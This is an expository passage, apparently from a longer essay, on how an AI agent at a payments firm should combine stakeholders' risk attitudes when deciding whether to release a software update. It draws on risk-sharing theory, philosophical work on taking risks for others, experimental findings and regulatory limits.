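Critics focus on the two coin tosses. In one, the owner and the engineer win or lose together, while in the other exactly one of them loses. Someone who cares about equality might prefer the first, but the theorem requires indifference between them. Smith notes that many writers have objected that the weighted sum ignores fairness in this way. Eliashberg and Winkler (1981), in *Risk Sharing and Group Decision Making*, address this problem by letting each member's utility depend on what every member receives, so that an engineer can mind being the only one to lose. The group then adds up these utilities. Their method also suits a single decision maker acting for a group, as an AI agent would be.

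### What the theorem leaves open

Harsanyi's theorem requires positive weights but doesn't determine them. Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo each own a third of the payments firm and have personal risk tolerances of $1m, $2m and $9m. Releasing tonight's update gives each a 90% chance of gaining about $0.67m and a 10% chance of losing about $2.67m. Waiting gives each $0.13m.

On the scale from the proof, releasing has a utility of 0.90 for all three, because it gives each a 90% chance of their best outcome. Waiting has a utility of 0.97 for Ada, 0.93 for Ben and 0.86 for Cleo, which are the chances of success at which each would be indifferent between releasing and waiting. With equal weights, waiting averages 0.92, so the agent should wait. Cleo's weight would have to be nearly three times that of each of the others for the agent to release.

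That ratio depends on the choice of scale. If the scales instead give each owner's first dollar of gain the same utility, Cleo's weight would have to be nearly nine times that of each of the others. Both scales describe the same preferences, so an agent can't follow the instruction "give everyone equal weight" until somebody has chosen a scale.

Harsanyi had a separate argument for equal weights. He imagined an impartial observer who had an equal chance of becoming any member of the group and would choose whatever was best on average. But the observer must still compare how much an outage matters to Ada with how much it matters to Cleo. Mongin and Pivato describe a related objection from the economist Amartya Sen, that a utility curve derived from choices among gambles may not measure well-being. Ada's curve shows how much she would give up to avoid a loss, which may differ from how much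 she would suffer from it.

Using a procedure without explicit weights does not avoid the problem. According to *A fungibility theorem*, if a policy cannot be changed to benefit one member without making another worse off, it maximises some weighted sum of the members' utilities, provided the possible policies satisfy a convexity condition (roughly, that the group can also choose mixtures of them). A firm that adopts such a policy as a compromise has therefore implicitly chosen weights.

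### Sharing the losses as well as the decision

The weights stop affecting the decision if the members can also choose how to divide the gains and losses. Borch (1962), in *Equilibrium in a Reinsurance Market*, studied insurance companies that trade parts of their risks with one another. A division is efficient if no other division would make one company better off without making another worse off. Borch's condition for this is that, in every outcome,

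k₁u₁′(y₁) = k₂u₂′(y₂) = … = kₙuₙ′(yₙ)

Here yᵢ is what member i receives in that outcome, uᵢ′ is the member's extra utility from one more dollar, and the k's are positive constants. Suppose a dollar after an outage is worth ten times as much to Ada as a dollar after a successful release, but only twice as much to Cleo. Both would gain if Cleo took more of the outage loss in return for more of the profit from success. They have exhausted such trades only when the ratio of Ada's value for an extra dollar to Cleo's is the same in every outcome.

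Wilson (1968), in *The Theory of Syndicates*, extended this analysis to syndicates, his term for groups whose members must make one decision under uncertainty and share the payoff. Hara and Kuzmics (2004), in *Representative Consumer's Risk Aversion and Efficient Risk-Sharing Rules*, restate his main result about risk attitudes, which is that a group's risk tolerance is the sum of its members' risk tolerances if they agree on the probabilities and share payoffs efficiently.

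Borch (1985), in *A Theory of Insurance Premiums*, derives this in a few lines. Let x be the group's total payoff and u its utility. Borch's condition says that kᵢuᵢ′(yᵢ) = u′(x) for each member. Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to x gives

yᵢ′(x) = ρᵢ / ρ

where ρᵢ is the member's risk tolerance and ρ is the group's. Each member therefore takes a share of the next dollar, gained or lost, in proportion to their tolerance. These shares must add up to one, so

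ρ = ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₙ

If one member is risk neutral, the group is too, and that member should carry all the risk.

With exponential utility, each person's risk tolerance is the same at every level of wealth, so the shares are constant. *Equilibrium in a Reinsurance Syndicate; Existence, Uniqueness and Characterization* (Aase, 1993) shows that each member then receives the fraction ρᵢ/ρ of the total, plus or minus a fixed side payment. The constants k, which act as the members' weights, affect only the side payments. Ada, Ben and Cleo could therefore disagree about how much each should benefit and still agree about whether to release.

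At their combined risk tolerance of $12m, the release is worth about $0.53m, so the group should accept it. The side payments in the table divide the benefit equally.

| | Ada | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal risk tolerance | $1m | $2m | $9m |
| **Equal thirds** | | | |
| Loss in an outage | $2.67m | $2.67m | $2.67m |
| Value of waiting | $0.13m | $0.13m | $0.13m |
| Value of releasing | −$0.64m | −$0.05m | $0.27m |
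| **Efficient sharing** | | | |
| Fraction of gains and losses | 1/12 | 1/6 | 3/4 |
| Loss in an outage, before side payments | $0.67m | $1.33m | $6m |
| Side payment, whatever happens | Receives $0.13m | Receives $0.09m | Pays $0.22m |
| Value of releasing | $0.18m | $0.18m | $0.18m |

If the owners each hold a third of the firm and cannot share the risk differently, Smith's formula gives target risk tolerances for the firm of $3m, $6m and $27m. The owners then value the release to the whole firm at −$1.93m, −$0.14m and $0.82m, so Ada and Ben would both vote to wait. Ada's exact figure is unreliable because her possible loss of $2.67m is large relative to her own tolerance of $1m, which makes the exponential curve less accurate, but she would clearly reject the release.

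Cleo couldn't persuade Ada and Ben with cash alone, because the release is worth only about $0.14m more to her than waiting, and together they would need about $0.96m to accept it. They would agree only if she also took on most of the loss from an outage. The right choice therefore depends on how losses are divided, even when the owners' attitudes, the update and the probabilities stay the same. An agent that used $12m before the owners had signed a sharing agreement would expose Ada and Ben to a gamble that both reject.

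### When the sum does not apply

Ordinary shares don't allow this kind of division, because someone who owns a tenth of the firm gets a tenth of its gains and bears a tenth of its losses. Jensen and Nielsen (2016), in *How Suboptimal are Linear Sharing Rules?*, estimated the cost of such a restriction to two investors who must hold one portfolio and split the proceeds in fixed proportions, as members of many pension schemes do. The cost could reach 10% to 20% of their initial wealth, or more, when their attitudes to risk differed enough, but was much smaller when their attitudes were similar.

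A sharing agreement also has to be enforceable. Cleo must be able to pay about $6.2m after an outage, including her side payments, and the three must settle the terms before the release. If she runs out of money, Ada and Ben will bear losses that they accepted only because she had agreed to cover them.

The weights can affect the choice unless the members' utility curves have the same shape. Pratt and Zeckhauser (1989), in *The Impact of Risk Sharing on Efficient Decision*, give the example of three oil companies considering a lease. If all three have exponential utility, they can decide whether to buy it before they agree how to divide the costs and revenues. The same is true if their curves all belong to certain other families, such as power curves with the same exponent. Otherwise, the better choice can depend on the division.

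Pratt and Zeckhauser also prove that any group without matching curves will sometimes reject each of two risky projects but unanimously accept a lottery that selects one of them at random. This can be sensible, because if one project suits Ada and the other suits Cleo, the lottery may offer both of them enough even though neither project alone does. But an agent set to a single risk tolerance couldn't reproduce that behavior. In *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules* (1983), Amershi and Stoeckenius had earlier corrected Wilson's account of groups whose members disagree about probabilities.

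### Averages, votes, bargains and vetoes

Firms that can't rearrange their owners' losses need some other rule. The simplest candidates lead to different choices for Ada, Ben and Cleo.

| Rule | Result | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Average the owners' target tolerances | $12m | Release |
| Average their certainty equivalents for the firm | −$0.42m | Wait |
| Use the median target | $6m | Wait |
| Let the most cautious owner veto | $3m | Wait |
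| Bargain over risk sharing and side payments | $12m | Release, with Cleo bearing most of the risk |

The average target matches Wilson's $12m because weighting each owner's target by their share gives back that owner's personal tolerance, so the weighted average always equals the sum of the personal tolerances. A software team would probably try this rule first, but it is the most misleading of the rules here because the agent will behave as if the owners had shared the risk efficiently, even when they haven't.

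Averaging certainty equivalents avoids that mistake because it counts how much Ada would pay to avoid the gamble. The agent would need to know everyone's stake as well as their risk tolerance. Smith notes that such a rule satisfies his three conditions for serving shareholders, though it doesn't follow expected utility theory.

Under the median rule, the agent uses the median owner's target. In a choice between a gamble and a sure sum, this gives the same result as a majority vote. The agent needs very little information. For tonight's update, it only has to know whether each owner's target is above or below $9.8m. Committees may already do something similar. Chen and Lambrecht cite an experiment by Ambrus, Greiner and Pathak (2015) in which the median member and those closest to the median had the most influence on a group's decision. But the rule ignores how much people have at stake. If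 Ben's target were slightly above $9.8m, the agent would release the update, even though Ada would lose the equivalent of $0.78m and Cleo would gain only $0.14m.

Jensen and Nielsen suggest a compromise that accounts for the size of such losses. Their portfolio manager chooses the investment policy under which both investors lose the same proportion of what each would have had alone. An agent that must either release or wait can't equalise losses, but it can avoid the option that would hurt someone most, so here it would wait.

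Bargaining gives everyone a reason to accept the result, because each member can refuse a deal that leaves them worse off. The parties need to know each other's tolerances and what will happen if they fail to agree. A range of deals would satisfy all three owners, and Borch thought the choice among them was best analysed as a cooperative game. John Nash's bargaining solution of 1950 selects the deal that maximises the product of the members' gains in utility. For the update, it would give Ada about $43,600 more in benefit than waiting would, Ben $44,200 and Cleo $44,500. More cautious people do slightly worse because extra gains add less to their utility. *Optimal Risk Exchanges* instead selects a single deal by requiring that no insurer profit at the others' expense in the long run, under a method of pricing risk that they all accept.

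A veto lets the most cautious person block any action they consider too risky, and the agent only has to ask whether anyone objects. But the rule leaves many choices undecided, so the firm needs a default for when people disagree. If the default is to wait, the veto favors caution only when waiting is safe. If the firm has a known security hole, for example, one person could veto the fix and force the others to keep running the risk of an attack.

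### How people could gain by misreporting

All of these rules depend on information that people may have reason to distort. Suppose the agent averages target tolerances. If Ada and Ben both claim targets close to zero, the average falls from $12m to $9m and the agent waits. Cleo can then claim $100m, which raises it to about $33m. She can always outdo them, because claimed tolerances cannot go below zero but have no upper limit.

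Averaging risk aversion, the inverse of tolerance, reverses the advantage. Ada could then pull the firm's tolerance as close to zero as she liked by exaggerating her aversion, whatever Cleo claimed. The choice of average therefore determines whether a stakeholder can control the agent by exaggerating boldness or by exaggerating caution.

Stakeholders can also sway Harsanyi's sum by exaggerating their attitudes to risk. On the scale from 0 to 1 with equal weights, Cleo could get the agent to release by claiming that she would accept a 79% chance of success when she needs 86%. The fixed scale does limit how far anyone can shift the result.

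The median rule is much more resistant to misreporting. Cleo's target of $27m is already above the median, so raising it changes nothing, and lowering it could only move the result in a direction she doesn't want. The same reasoning applies to Ada in reverse. Ben's target is the median, so he can get what he wants by telling the truth. However, people can still trade votes or lobby over who belongs to the group.

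In bargaining, an owner who exaggerates their caution gets a larger side payment but a smaller share of a gamble that is worth taking. If Ada claimed a tolerance of $0.5m instead of her true $1m, and the owners divided the apparent benefit equally, she would end up about $3,600 better off than if she had been honest, while Ben and Cleo would each lose about $8,300. If she claimed $0.2m, she would end up about $6,100 worse off. Efficient sharing therefore limits the gain from lying, whereas an owner who exaggerates to sway an average gives up nothing.

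Under a veto, people who really want to wait can object honestly, but an owner who is happy to release could pretend to want the same and hold out for a payment. An agent would not solve these problems by inferring people's risk tolerances from their messages and past decisions instead of asking, because people who knew what it was looking for could write more anxious or more daring messages.

### Who belongs in the group

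"Everyone affected" is a very large group for a payments firm, and the choice of whom to include can matter more than the rule for combining their risk attitudes. If the fifty engineers from the earlier example voted alongside the three owners, they would outvote the owners every time. The engineers gain nothing from a release, so they would vote to wait even if the chance of an outage were 1%. Under a veto, each new member can only make the agent more cautious. Under Wilson's sum, however, each new member who takes a share of the gains and losses adds to the group's risk tolerance.

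Weighing what each engineer stands to lose gives a more sensible result than counting votes. Tonight's release gives each engineer a 0.5% chance of losing $100,000. An engineer with a risk tolerance of $50,000 would accept about $1,600 in advance to bear that risk, or $79,000 for all fifty. If the owners share the risk efficiently, the release is worth $132,000 more to them than waiting, so they could pay the engineers. With a risk tolerance of $30,000, each engineer would need about $3,800, for a total of $190,000. That exceeds the owners' benefit, so the agent should wait.

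Efficient sharing would be cheaper. The firm could promise $100,000 to any engineer who loses their job because of an outage. This would cost the owners the equivalent of about $51,000, however cautious the engineers were, because it moves the risk to people who can bear it more easily. The release would still be worth about $0.48m, and the agent could go ahead. So a firm that wants its agent to take more risk may do better to change its severance terms than to argue about the agent's settings.

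Some people's interests can enter the calculation twice. The pension fund's managers act for its members, so the agent shouldn't count both. A regulator acts for the public and has no payoff of its own from the update. If the agent treated the regulator's 5% limit as one more attitude to average, the other stakeholders could outweigh it, and the compromise would then break the law.

The firm also has to decide what the weights should reflect. In Chen and Lambrecht's model, investors' weights depend on how much capital each contributes and on their risk aversion. Exactly one set of weights leaves every investor as well off in the group as they would be investing alone. Equal weights produce more total utility but redistribute wealth, so members who would lose have no reason to join. Chen and Lambrecht add that a contribution can take the form of work at below-market pay, which would give some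 early engineers a claim to some weight. Customers contribute no capital, so on this basis their weight would be zero.

Weights based on contributions suit partners who are free to leave, but are hard to justify for people who never chose to take part. The compromise view was meant to include those people. If the weights instead reflect what each person could lose relative to their means, the engineers and customers count for much more. Neither Harsanyi's theorem nor Wilson's shows which basis for the weights is right.

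### What money can and cannot cover

Wilson's method works only for losses that one person can take over from another by paying money. A lost salary is largely such a loss, though some engineers would value their work or their colleagues at more than $100,000. The firm can also cover customers' late fees if it can find the customers and pay them quickly. But a refund won't make up for the loss of a customer's home after a failed rent payment.

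Only some of the harm from a damaged reputation can be transferred to someone else. The owners can share the cost of lost business like any other financial loss, and Cleo can take over Ada's share. But the engineer who approved the update may also find it harder to get another job, and Cleo can't take over the blame for the update.

Safety is even harder to price. Many workers accept slightly more dangerous jobs for higher pay, so small risks of injury do have a price. But few people would accept any sum for certain death, and scaling up the price of a small risk is a poor way to estimate the price of a large one. If no payment could make up for someone's loss, the exponential formula sets no upper limit on the compensation they need, however small the probability of that loss. Their objection then works as a veto, and almost any action by the agent would give somebody such a veto.

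Harsanyi's sum can include losses such as injuries and lost homes because it adds utilities rather than dollars. It can treat an injury as very bad but not infinitely bad, so an improbable injury counts for little. But when payments can't shift the losses between people, the decision depends on the weight given to each person's utility, and someone has to choose those weights. For financial losses that a contract actually divides among the owners, a firm could have its agent use the sum of their risk tolerances. For injuries and lost homes, it would have to tell the agent how much each person's loss counts, or set a limit on the risk.

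## The view that the agent should favour those who bear the losses

The fourth answer gives the most say to the people who would be harmed if the agent took a risk and it went badly, such as the engineers and customers, whatever their rank and whether or not they own shares. Under a compromise, large enough gains to other people can always outweigh their losses, but under the fourth answer the firm must also be able to justify the risk to those who would bear the losses.

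Negligence law contains a version of this idea. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite the British case *Donoghue v Stevenson*, which requires people to take reasonable care toward anyone their acts closely and directly affect. They also quote the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who holds that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only if it is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. By Hansson's test, engineers may have to accept some risk from bold releases if they share in the gains, but not if they face only the losses.

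Because the engineers gain nothing from tonight's release, even the boldest of them would want the agent to wait. Their attitudes to risk matter once they have something to gain. If the firm offered them a bonus for each overnight release, some would accept a smaller bonus than others, and the agent would need to know whose caution to follow.

### Three rules for choosing for someone else

Thoma (2022), in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, approaches this question through a medical example. One treatment costs a patient two years of life for certain. Another has a 10% chance of costing 18 years and otherwise costs nothing. The gamble costs 1.8 years on average, so a risk-neutral patient would take it, but a more cautious patient could reasonably prefer to lose the two years. Suppose a doctor has to choose, and agrees with the patient about the probabilities and about how much each year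 is worth. Thoma distinguishes three rules that the doctor could follow:

- Under the permissive rule, the doctor may use any reasonable attitude to risk, including their own.
- Under the required rule, the doctor must use one particular attitude, such as risk neutrality or great caution, whatever the patient's attitude is.
- Under the deferential rule, the doctor must use the patient's attitude, or a best guess after taking reasonable steps to find out.

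Philosophers have defended deference in two main ways. Some argue that a person's attitude to risk partly determines which gambles are in their interest, so the certain loss is better for the cautious patient. Others argue that respect for autonomy requires the doctor to choose as the patient would.

Thoma thinks the strength of both arguments depends on what a risk attitude is. Suppose the doctor gives the cautious patient the risky treatment and the patient loses no years. If the patient's caution was only a strategy for keeping as many years as possible, the patient got everything they wanted. If the patient also minded facing the 10% chance itself, the doctor deprived them of something they valued, and any reason to respect the patient's values is also a reason to respect their risk attitude.

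The case for deference is weaker if caution is only a strategy. Thoma compares such caution to a shopper's habit of always taking the left of two identical lettuces, which someone shopping for them could ignore without disrespect. A risk attitude may be more central to a person's character than this habit, but even a cautious person might be happy for someone more daring to act for them.

The case for deference is also stronger when the person affected would normally make the choice. A patient normally chooses their own treatment, but an engineer has no general right to decide when the firm releases software. The engineers are more like citizens affected by a public policy, so the firm has less reason to match their attitudes to risk exactly, though it still has to consider their interests.

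### Buchak's cautious default

Under the philosopher Lara Buchak's Risk Principle, the chooser should use the affected person's risk attitude if it is known, and otherwise assume that the person has the most cautious attitude within reason. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen, 2024) examines the principle in detail.

Clatterbuck and colleagues repeat her example of a carpool driver who discovers that the back seat belts don't work. The driver would need everyone's permission to set off anyway, but not to get the belts repaired and arrive late, even if all the passengers would have preferred to ride without belts.

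Buchak's theory of risk keeps caution separate from how much someone values each outcome. For a gamble with two outcomes,

value = u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)]

where u is the utility of an outcome, p is the probability of the better one, and r is a risk function that converts this probability into a weight. If r(p) equals p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. A cautious person has a lower r, so the prospect of the better outcome counts for less.

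She suggests that a person can reasonably care five times as much about the worse half of the possible outcomes as about the better half, but not much more. For a coin toss, r(0.5) is then 1/6, and the person would risk losing $1 only for a chance to win at least $5. The simplest risk function that fits this limit multiplies the probability of an unlikely loss by 5/3. At this limit, an engineer would therefore treat tonight's 0.5% chance of losing $100,000 as if it were about 0.83%, and would want a bonus of at least $833, compared with $500 for a risk-neutral engineer. Both figures would double if losing the job were as bad for the engineer as losing $200,000.

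Buchak argues for erring toward caution because no reasonable person could fault someone for being too careful on their behalf, within reason, though they could fault someone for being too bold. Thoma points out that Buchak states this asymmetry without explaining it. Buchak later offered the explanation that a gamble distributes good and bad fortune among a person's possible future selves, and that fairness favors the worst off. But this would also justify caution when choosing for someone known to be bold, and in that case Buchak wants the chooser to defer to that person.

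### More caution than people want, or an average

Luc Bovens, another philosopher, thinks that someone may reasonably choose more cautiously for other people than those people would for themselves, even when those people are rational and fully informed. The chooser is responsible for the result and may refuse to let "such bad outcomes happen on my watch". On this basis, a manager at the payments firm could hold back a release that every engineer had accepted.

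Thoma doubts that responsibility supports caution in particular. If choosers are entitled to set the risk attitude, it is unclear why they may be more cautious than the person affected but not bolder. And if the reason for caution is that the chooser would feel terrible after a failure, then the choice is partly for the chooser's own benefit.

An AI agent cannot answer for its mistakes, so the prerogative would have to belong to a person. Clatterbuck and colleagues think it very plausible that developers' own risk attitudes should count, because developers share responsibility for what their agents do. On Bovens's argument, a responsible manager may therefore make the agent more cautious, but the agent has no prerogative of its own.

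Tobey Scharding rejects deference to each individual because a public risk affects many people with different attitudes, and no single decision can match them all. In a 2021 paper that Thoma cites, Scharding proposes that a public risk is justifiable if it is acceptable given the population's average risk attitude. This standard gives a clear answer without letting the most fearful person decide for everyone, but it can impose a risk on people who would refuse it.

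### The engineers' bonus

Suppose the payments firm offers each of its fifty engineers $700 if it releases the update tonight. Forty of them would accept the risk for $550, and the other ten would want $800. They all value money the same way and differ only in how cautious they are.

| Rule | Bonus needed per engineer | Result at $700 |
|---|---|---|
| Any reasonable attitude (permissive) | Any figure from $500 to $833 | The agent may release or wait |
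| Risk neutrality (required) | $500 | Release |
| Most cautious reasonable attitude (Buchak's default, if attitudes are unknown) | $833 | Wait |
| Each engineer's own attitude (deferential) | $550 for forty, $800 for ten | Ten engineers object |
| Average attitude (Scharding) | $600 | Release |

The permissive range is based on the assumption that reasonable attitudes to risk run from risk neutrality to Buchak's limit. If the firm has asked the engineers about their attitudes, the agent should defer to them under Buchak's principle, and ten people would still object. Paying each of the ten an extra $100, or $1,000 in total, would remove their objections.

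Even under the cautious default, paying all fifty engineers $833 each would cost the firm only about $42,000, while releasing gains it $600,000 more on average than waiting. When money can cover the losses, whether the firm pays at all matters far more than which rule sets the amount. The choice of rule matters more for losses that can't be made good with money, such as a customer's home.

### Mogensen's objections

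The Risk Principle covers one person at a time, but Buchak extended it to groups in her work on climate policy. She argued that choices which mainly affect future people should be very cautious because nobody knows those people's risk attitudes. Richard Pettigrew then showed, in a simplified model, that someone who combined such caution with the aim of maximizing total welfare might have to favor human extinction, since humanity's survival could turn out terribly. Mogensen argues that respect for other people's risk attitudes supports neither this degree of caution nor favoring extinction.

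Pettigrew would first combine everyone's risk attitudes into one, using a weighted average that favors the more cautious, and then apply it to the group's total welfare. The alternative is to first calculate how each person would value the gamble and then combine those valuations. The two methods give the same result if everyone is risk neutral, but can give different results if people are cautious. In Mogensen's example, Afryea and Beom-seok have the same cautious attitude and get prizes that depend on which of 100 lottery tickets is drawn.

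| Ticket | Option E: Afryea | Option E: Beom-seok | Option F: Afryea | Option F: Beom-seok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–89 | $1m | $0 | $1m | $0 |
| 90–99 | $5m | $1m | $1m | $5m |
| 100 | $0 | $1m | $1m | $0 |

On every ticket, both options pay the same two prizes and differ at most in who gets which. Total welfare is therefore the same whichever option the agent picks. Yet both people prefer F. It guarantees Afryea $1m, removing her 1% chance of getting nothing. It lowers Beom-seok's chance of a prize from 11% to 10% but makes the prize five times as large.

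Mogensen argues that anyone who accepts Buchak's principle out of respect for others should choose F, because both people would choose it for themselves. But F does not lead to a better outcome on any ticket, so someone who judges actions only by their outcomes has no reason to prefer it and cannot use the principle as Pettigrew's argument requires. The principle needs a different moral basis, such as a duty to make choices one can justify to each person.

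Valuing a gamble person by person fails when a choice affects who will exist, because someone who might never be born has no level of welfare in some of the outcomes. Mogensen considers fixing this by valuing each possible population separately, but finds that this method can rank an option lower only because it adds a person with a life worth living. In one example, adding the person lowers the option's score from 6.67 to 4.56.

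The payments firm's agent doesn't have this second problem, since its engineers and customers exist whatever it decides. But it does have to apply a cautious attitude to each person's risk before combining the results. Suppose the firm must save $100,000 after an outage. It can either dismiss one of its fifty engineers by lot, costing that person $100,000, or cut each engineer's pay by $2,000. The engineers' total loss is certain and the same either way, so an agent that applied a cautious attitude to the total would rank the two options equally. At Buchak's limit, however, each engineer would find a 2% chance of dismissal as bad as a certain loss of about $3,300, so all fifty would prefer the pay cut.

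### How people choose for others

*Decision making for others involving risk* (Polman and Wu, 2020) combined the results of earlier studies and found no consistent tendency for people to take less risk for others than for themselves. Such a tendency might have suggested that people accept a duty of caution. The average difference between choices for others and for oneself was only 0.10 standard deviations, according to *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing* (Mayiwar, 2025). In high-stakes hypothetical scenarios, Polman and Wu found much larger effects, of 0.66 to 0.78, in the opposite direction. They also found that people's predictions of what others would choose had little to do with what they chose for them, so people do not seem to be deferring to others either.

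Other reviews suggest that the setting matters. *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2019) analysed 78 effects from 49 studies with 7,576 participants and found no overall difference between the risks people took for themselves and for others. People were more cautious for others in medical decisions but took more risks for them in decisions about personal relationships. A meta-analysis by Atanasov, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *We are more risk-averse for other people* (2021), found that people were more cautious for others when the choice could lead to a loss (by 0.33 standard deviations) but not when it involved only gains.

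Mayiwar's own experiments are closer to the payments firm's situation. They involved 1,337 financial advisers, managers and other employees in Norway, who chose between a safe and a risky option either for themselves or for a client or colleague. In two of the four experiments, leaders at a local government organization and a hospital considered layoffs. Mayiwar found no consistent difference between choices for oneself and for others. Participants in all four experiments took more risk when the scenario described the outcomes as losses, which suggests that wording affected these professionals more than whether they were choosing for themselves or someone else.

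Even a large and consistent difference between how cautiously people choose for others and for themselves would not settle the moral question, because people can be cautious for bad reasons. In the experiments reported in *Anti-social motives explain increased risk aversion for others in decisions from experience* (Olschewski, Dietsch and Ludvig, 2019), participants were more cautious for others only when the risky option was better on average, so their caution tended to cost the other person money. *Self-Other Differences in Decision-Making under Risk* proposes another motive, that people who choose for others expect blame if things go badly. An AI agent that learned from managers' past choices for their staff could pick up either motive along with any real concern for the staff.

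### Proxies and tools

Clatterbuck and colleagues apply Thoma's rules to AI agents using two models. A proxy agent represents its user, much as an executor carries out a dead person's wishes, so it should copy the user's risk attitude. An off-the-shelf tool exists to get good results. Its developer either sets its risk attitude or offers several versions, and the user chooses among them after seeing their track records, as employees choose among retirement funds. Developers can also combine the two models, for example by building an agent that follows its user's attitude unless that attitude is unreasonable.

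Both models start from the user, who in a firm is often not the person with the most to lose. A proxy for the founder would wait tonight and one for the pension fund would release, but neither would be deferring to the engineers. Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss people in the engineers' position under developers' duties to society, and recommend limits that stop users from imposing reckless risks on others. A developer with thousands of business customers can set such limits only roughly, because it doesn't know what severance pay each firm offers or what an outage would do to its customers, so the firm would have to supply that detail.

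Developers must also choose a default for users whose attitudes they don't know. Clatterbuck and colleagues question whether it should be as cautious as Buchak's principle implies. The carpool example covers the harm of exposing people to a worse outcome but not the harm of denying them a better one. Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce hypothetical figures from the broker Charles Schwab for $10,000 invested from 1970 to 2014. A conservative portfolio grew to $389,519 and an aggressive one to $892,028, though the maximum loss was 44.4% for the aggressive portfolio and 14.0% for the conservative one. A client who wanted the aggressive portfolio and got the conservative one would have good reason to complain.

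They add that treating a missed gain as less serious than an equal loss already assumes a strong aversion to risk, so it cannot be a neutral reason for a cautious default. Developers should instead compare how much harm each kind of mistake would do. An agent at Buchak's limit would value tonight's release at about $0.33m to the firm and would wait. Caution is the smaller mistake here because a bold firm loses less by waiting than a cautious firm loses by releasing, but the reverse could be true of other updates.

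### Victims of caution and consent through pay

Caution can also hurt the people it is supposed to protect. Suppose the current software has a security hole, and waiting leaves a 6% chance of a breach that would cost each customer $400. Releasing the update would close the hole but carry a 10% chance of an outage that would cost each customer $200. Waiting costs a customer $24 on average and releasing costs $20, so an agent that treated waiting as automatically safe would choose wrongly. Releasing is still better under the most cautious attitude Buchak considers reasonable, because her weights increase both figures by two-thirds.

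Philosophers disagree about whether choosing for people in a desperate position calls for more caution or less. Thoma describes an argument by Hecht that someone may take risks on behalf of people whose attitudes to risk are unknown if the gamble offers them a chance of a minimally decent life. Jonker argues that we owe vulnerable people especially careful choices. If the payments firm were about to close and dismiss all fifty engineers, a release that might save it could be better for them even with a high chance of an outage.

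Contractarians reply that workers accepted such risks in return for their pay. If so, that would be a reason to defer to the workers. An engineer who turned down a safer job for a higher salary has given some evidence of how they weigh the risk, and an agent that waited in order to protect that engineer would be overriding their choice.

But a salary is evidence of consent only if the engineer knew the risk and had a real alternative. Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that users who make an informed choice among AI systems with different risk profiles take on some responsibility for the risk, and that developers should publish track records so that users can make such a choice. The engineers would need a record of how often the agent's releases cause outages and how many people lose their jobs afterward.

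Informed consent may not be enough to justify extreme risks. Clatterbuck and colleagues ask whether a developer could responsibly offer a financial assistant that might put all of a client's savings into lottery tickets, even if the client wanted such an assistant. Workplace safety law similarly forbids employers from exposing workers to some dangers that the workers would accept for higher pay.

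## Regulators' limits as fixed boundaries or as costs

Like those safety laws, the payments regulator's 5% limit on the chance of an outage applies whether or not the people affected would accept more risk. The agent could treat the limit as a fixed boundary, or it could treat a breach as a cost and compare the likely fine with what the release would earn.

### A ceiling or a deduction

A boundary removes options before the agent compares the rest. The agent solves

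maximise CE(a) subject to P(harm | a) ≤ α

where CE(a) is the certainty equivalent of action a at the firm's risk tolerance, and α is the ceiling. Tonight's release has a 10% chance of an outage and α is 5%, so the agent waits whatever the owners want.

If the rule is only a cost, every option stays available but some are worth less. Suppose the regulator detects a breach with probability q and then imposes a fine F. A risk-neutral firm would choose the action that does

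maximise E[x(a)] − qF

where x(a) is the payoff and the firm deducts qF only for actions that break the rule. A risk-averse firm would deduct slightly more, because the fine is another uncertain loss. In the table, the regulator detects one breach in five and fines the firm $2m, whether or not an outage follows.

| Risk tolerance | Value of releasing before the fine | Value after the fine | Choice if the rule is a cost | Choice if the rule is a boundary |
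|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5m | −$0.47m | −$0.94m | Wait | Wait |
| $20m | $0.74m | $0.33m | Wait | Wait |
| $1bn | almost $1m | $0.60m | Release | Wait |

Waiting is worth $0.4m, so the fine changes the choice at a risk tolerance of $20m but not at $1bn. To deter the pension fund, the regulator would need a fine of about $3m, and more for an update with a larger payoff. When the agent treats the rule as a cost, the owners' attitude to risk still affects how often the public faces an outage.

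### Per release or per year

A ceiling needs a period as well as a percentage. If each update has an independent 0.1% chance of causing an outage, every one of them easily passes a 5% limit per release. Under a 5% limit per year, the firm can make n releases as long as

1 − 0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05

which allows 51. The 52nd would raise the yearly chance of at least one outage to 5.07%. A firm whose agent releases several updates a day would reach this limit within weeks.

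The agent must also count past risks that led to no harm. If it looked only at the chance of an outage during the rest of the year, it could take a 5% risk every month and appear compliant each time, even though the chance of at least one outage over the twelve months would be 46%.

Randomising could also defeat a badly worded limit. If an agent tossed a coin to decide whether to release tonight or wait, its overall chance of causing an outage would be 5%, which technically meets the ceiling. The limit therefore has to apply to the action the agent takes after the toss.

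A limit on probability alone does not control the size of the harm. If one hidden flaw affects all 51 updates, the chance of any outage may be lower than the formula implies, but the updates could all fail together. A regulator concerned about simultaneous failures needs a second limit, such as a maximum time customers can be without service.

### Delaware law on profitable illegality

The business judgment rule gives Delaware directors freedom over business risk, but it does not cover knowing violations of the law. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) explains that the state grants corporate charters only for lawful purposes, and that directors who intentionally cause a company to violate the law breach their duty of good faith. If the payments firm's board knew about the 5% limit, it could not authorise tonight's release by showing that the profit exceeded the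 fine, and it could not give the agent the power to do so.

In the case of Massey Energy, a coal company, the illegal risk fell on workers. In 2010 an explosion at one of its mines killed 29 miners. According to Quimbee's *In re Massey Energy Company Derivative and Class Action Litigation*, official reports blamed the company's chronic failure to comply with safety regulations. Shareholders alleged that the board and chief executive had knowingly kept breaking the rules after a criminal conviction and an earlier settlement. Delaware Business Court Insider (2011) reports that the judge, Leo Strine, found that the shareholders had probably stated a valid claim against the directors.

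Such a claim is hard to win. According to the law firm Potter Anderson's summary of the case, the shareholders would have had to prove that independent directors knew they were failing in their duty to oversee the company. Strine refused to protect the claims' value by halting an $8.5bn merger. Delaware law thus forbids directors to treat illegality as a business expense, but the threat of damages is only a weak deterrent.

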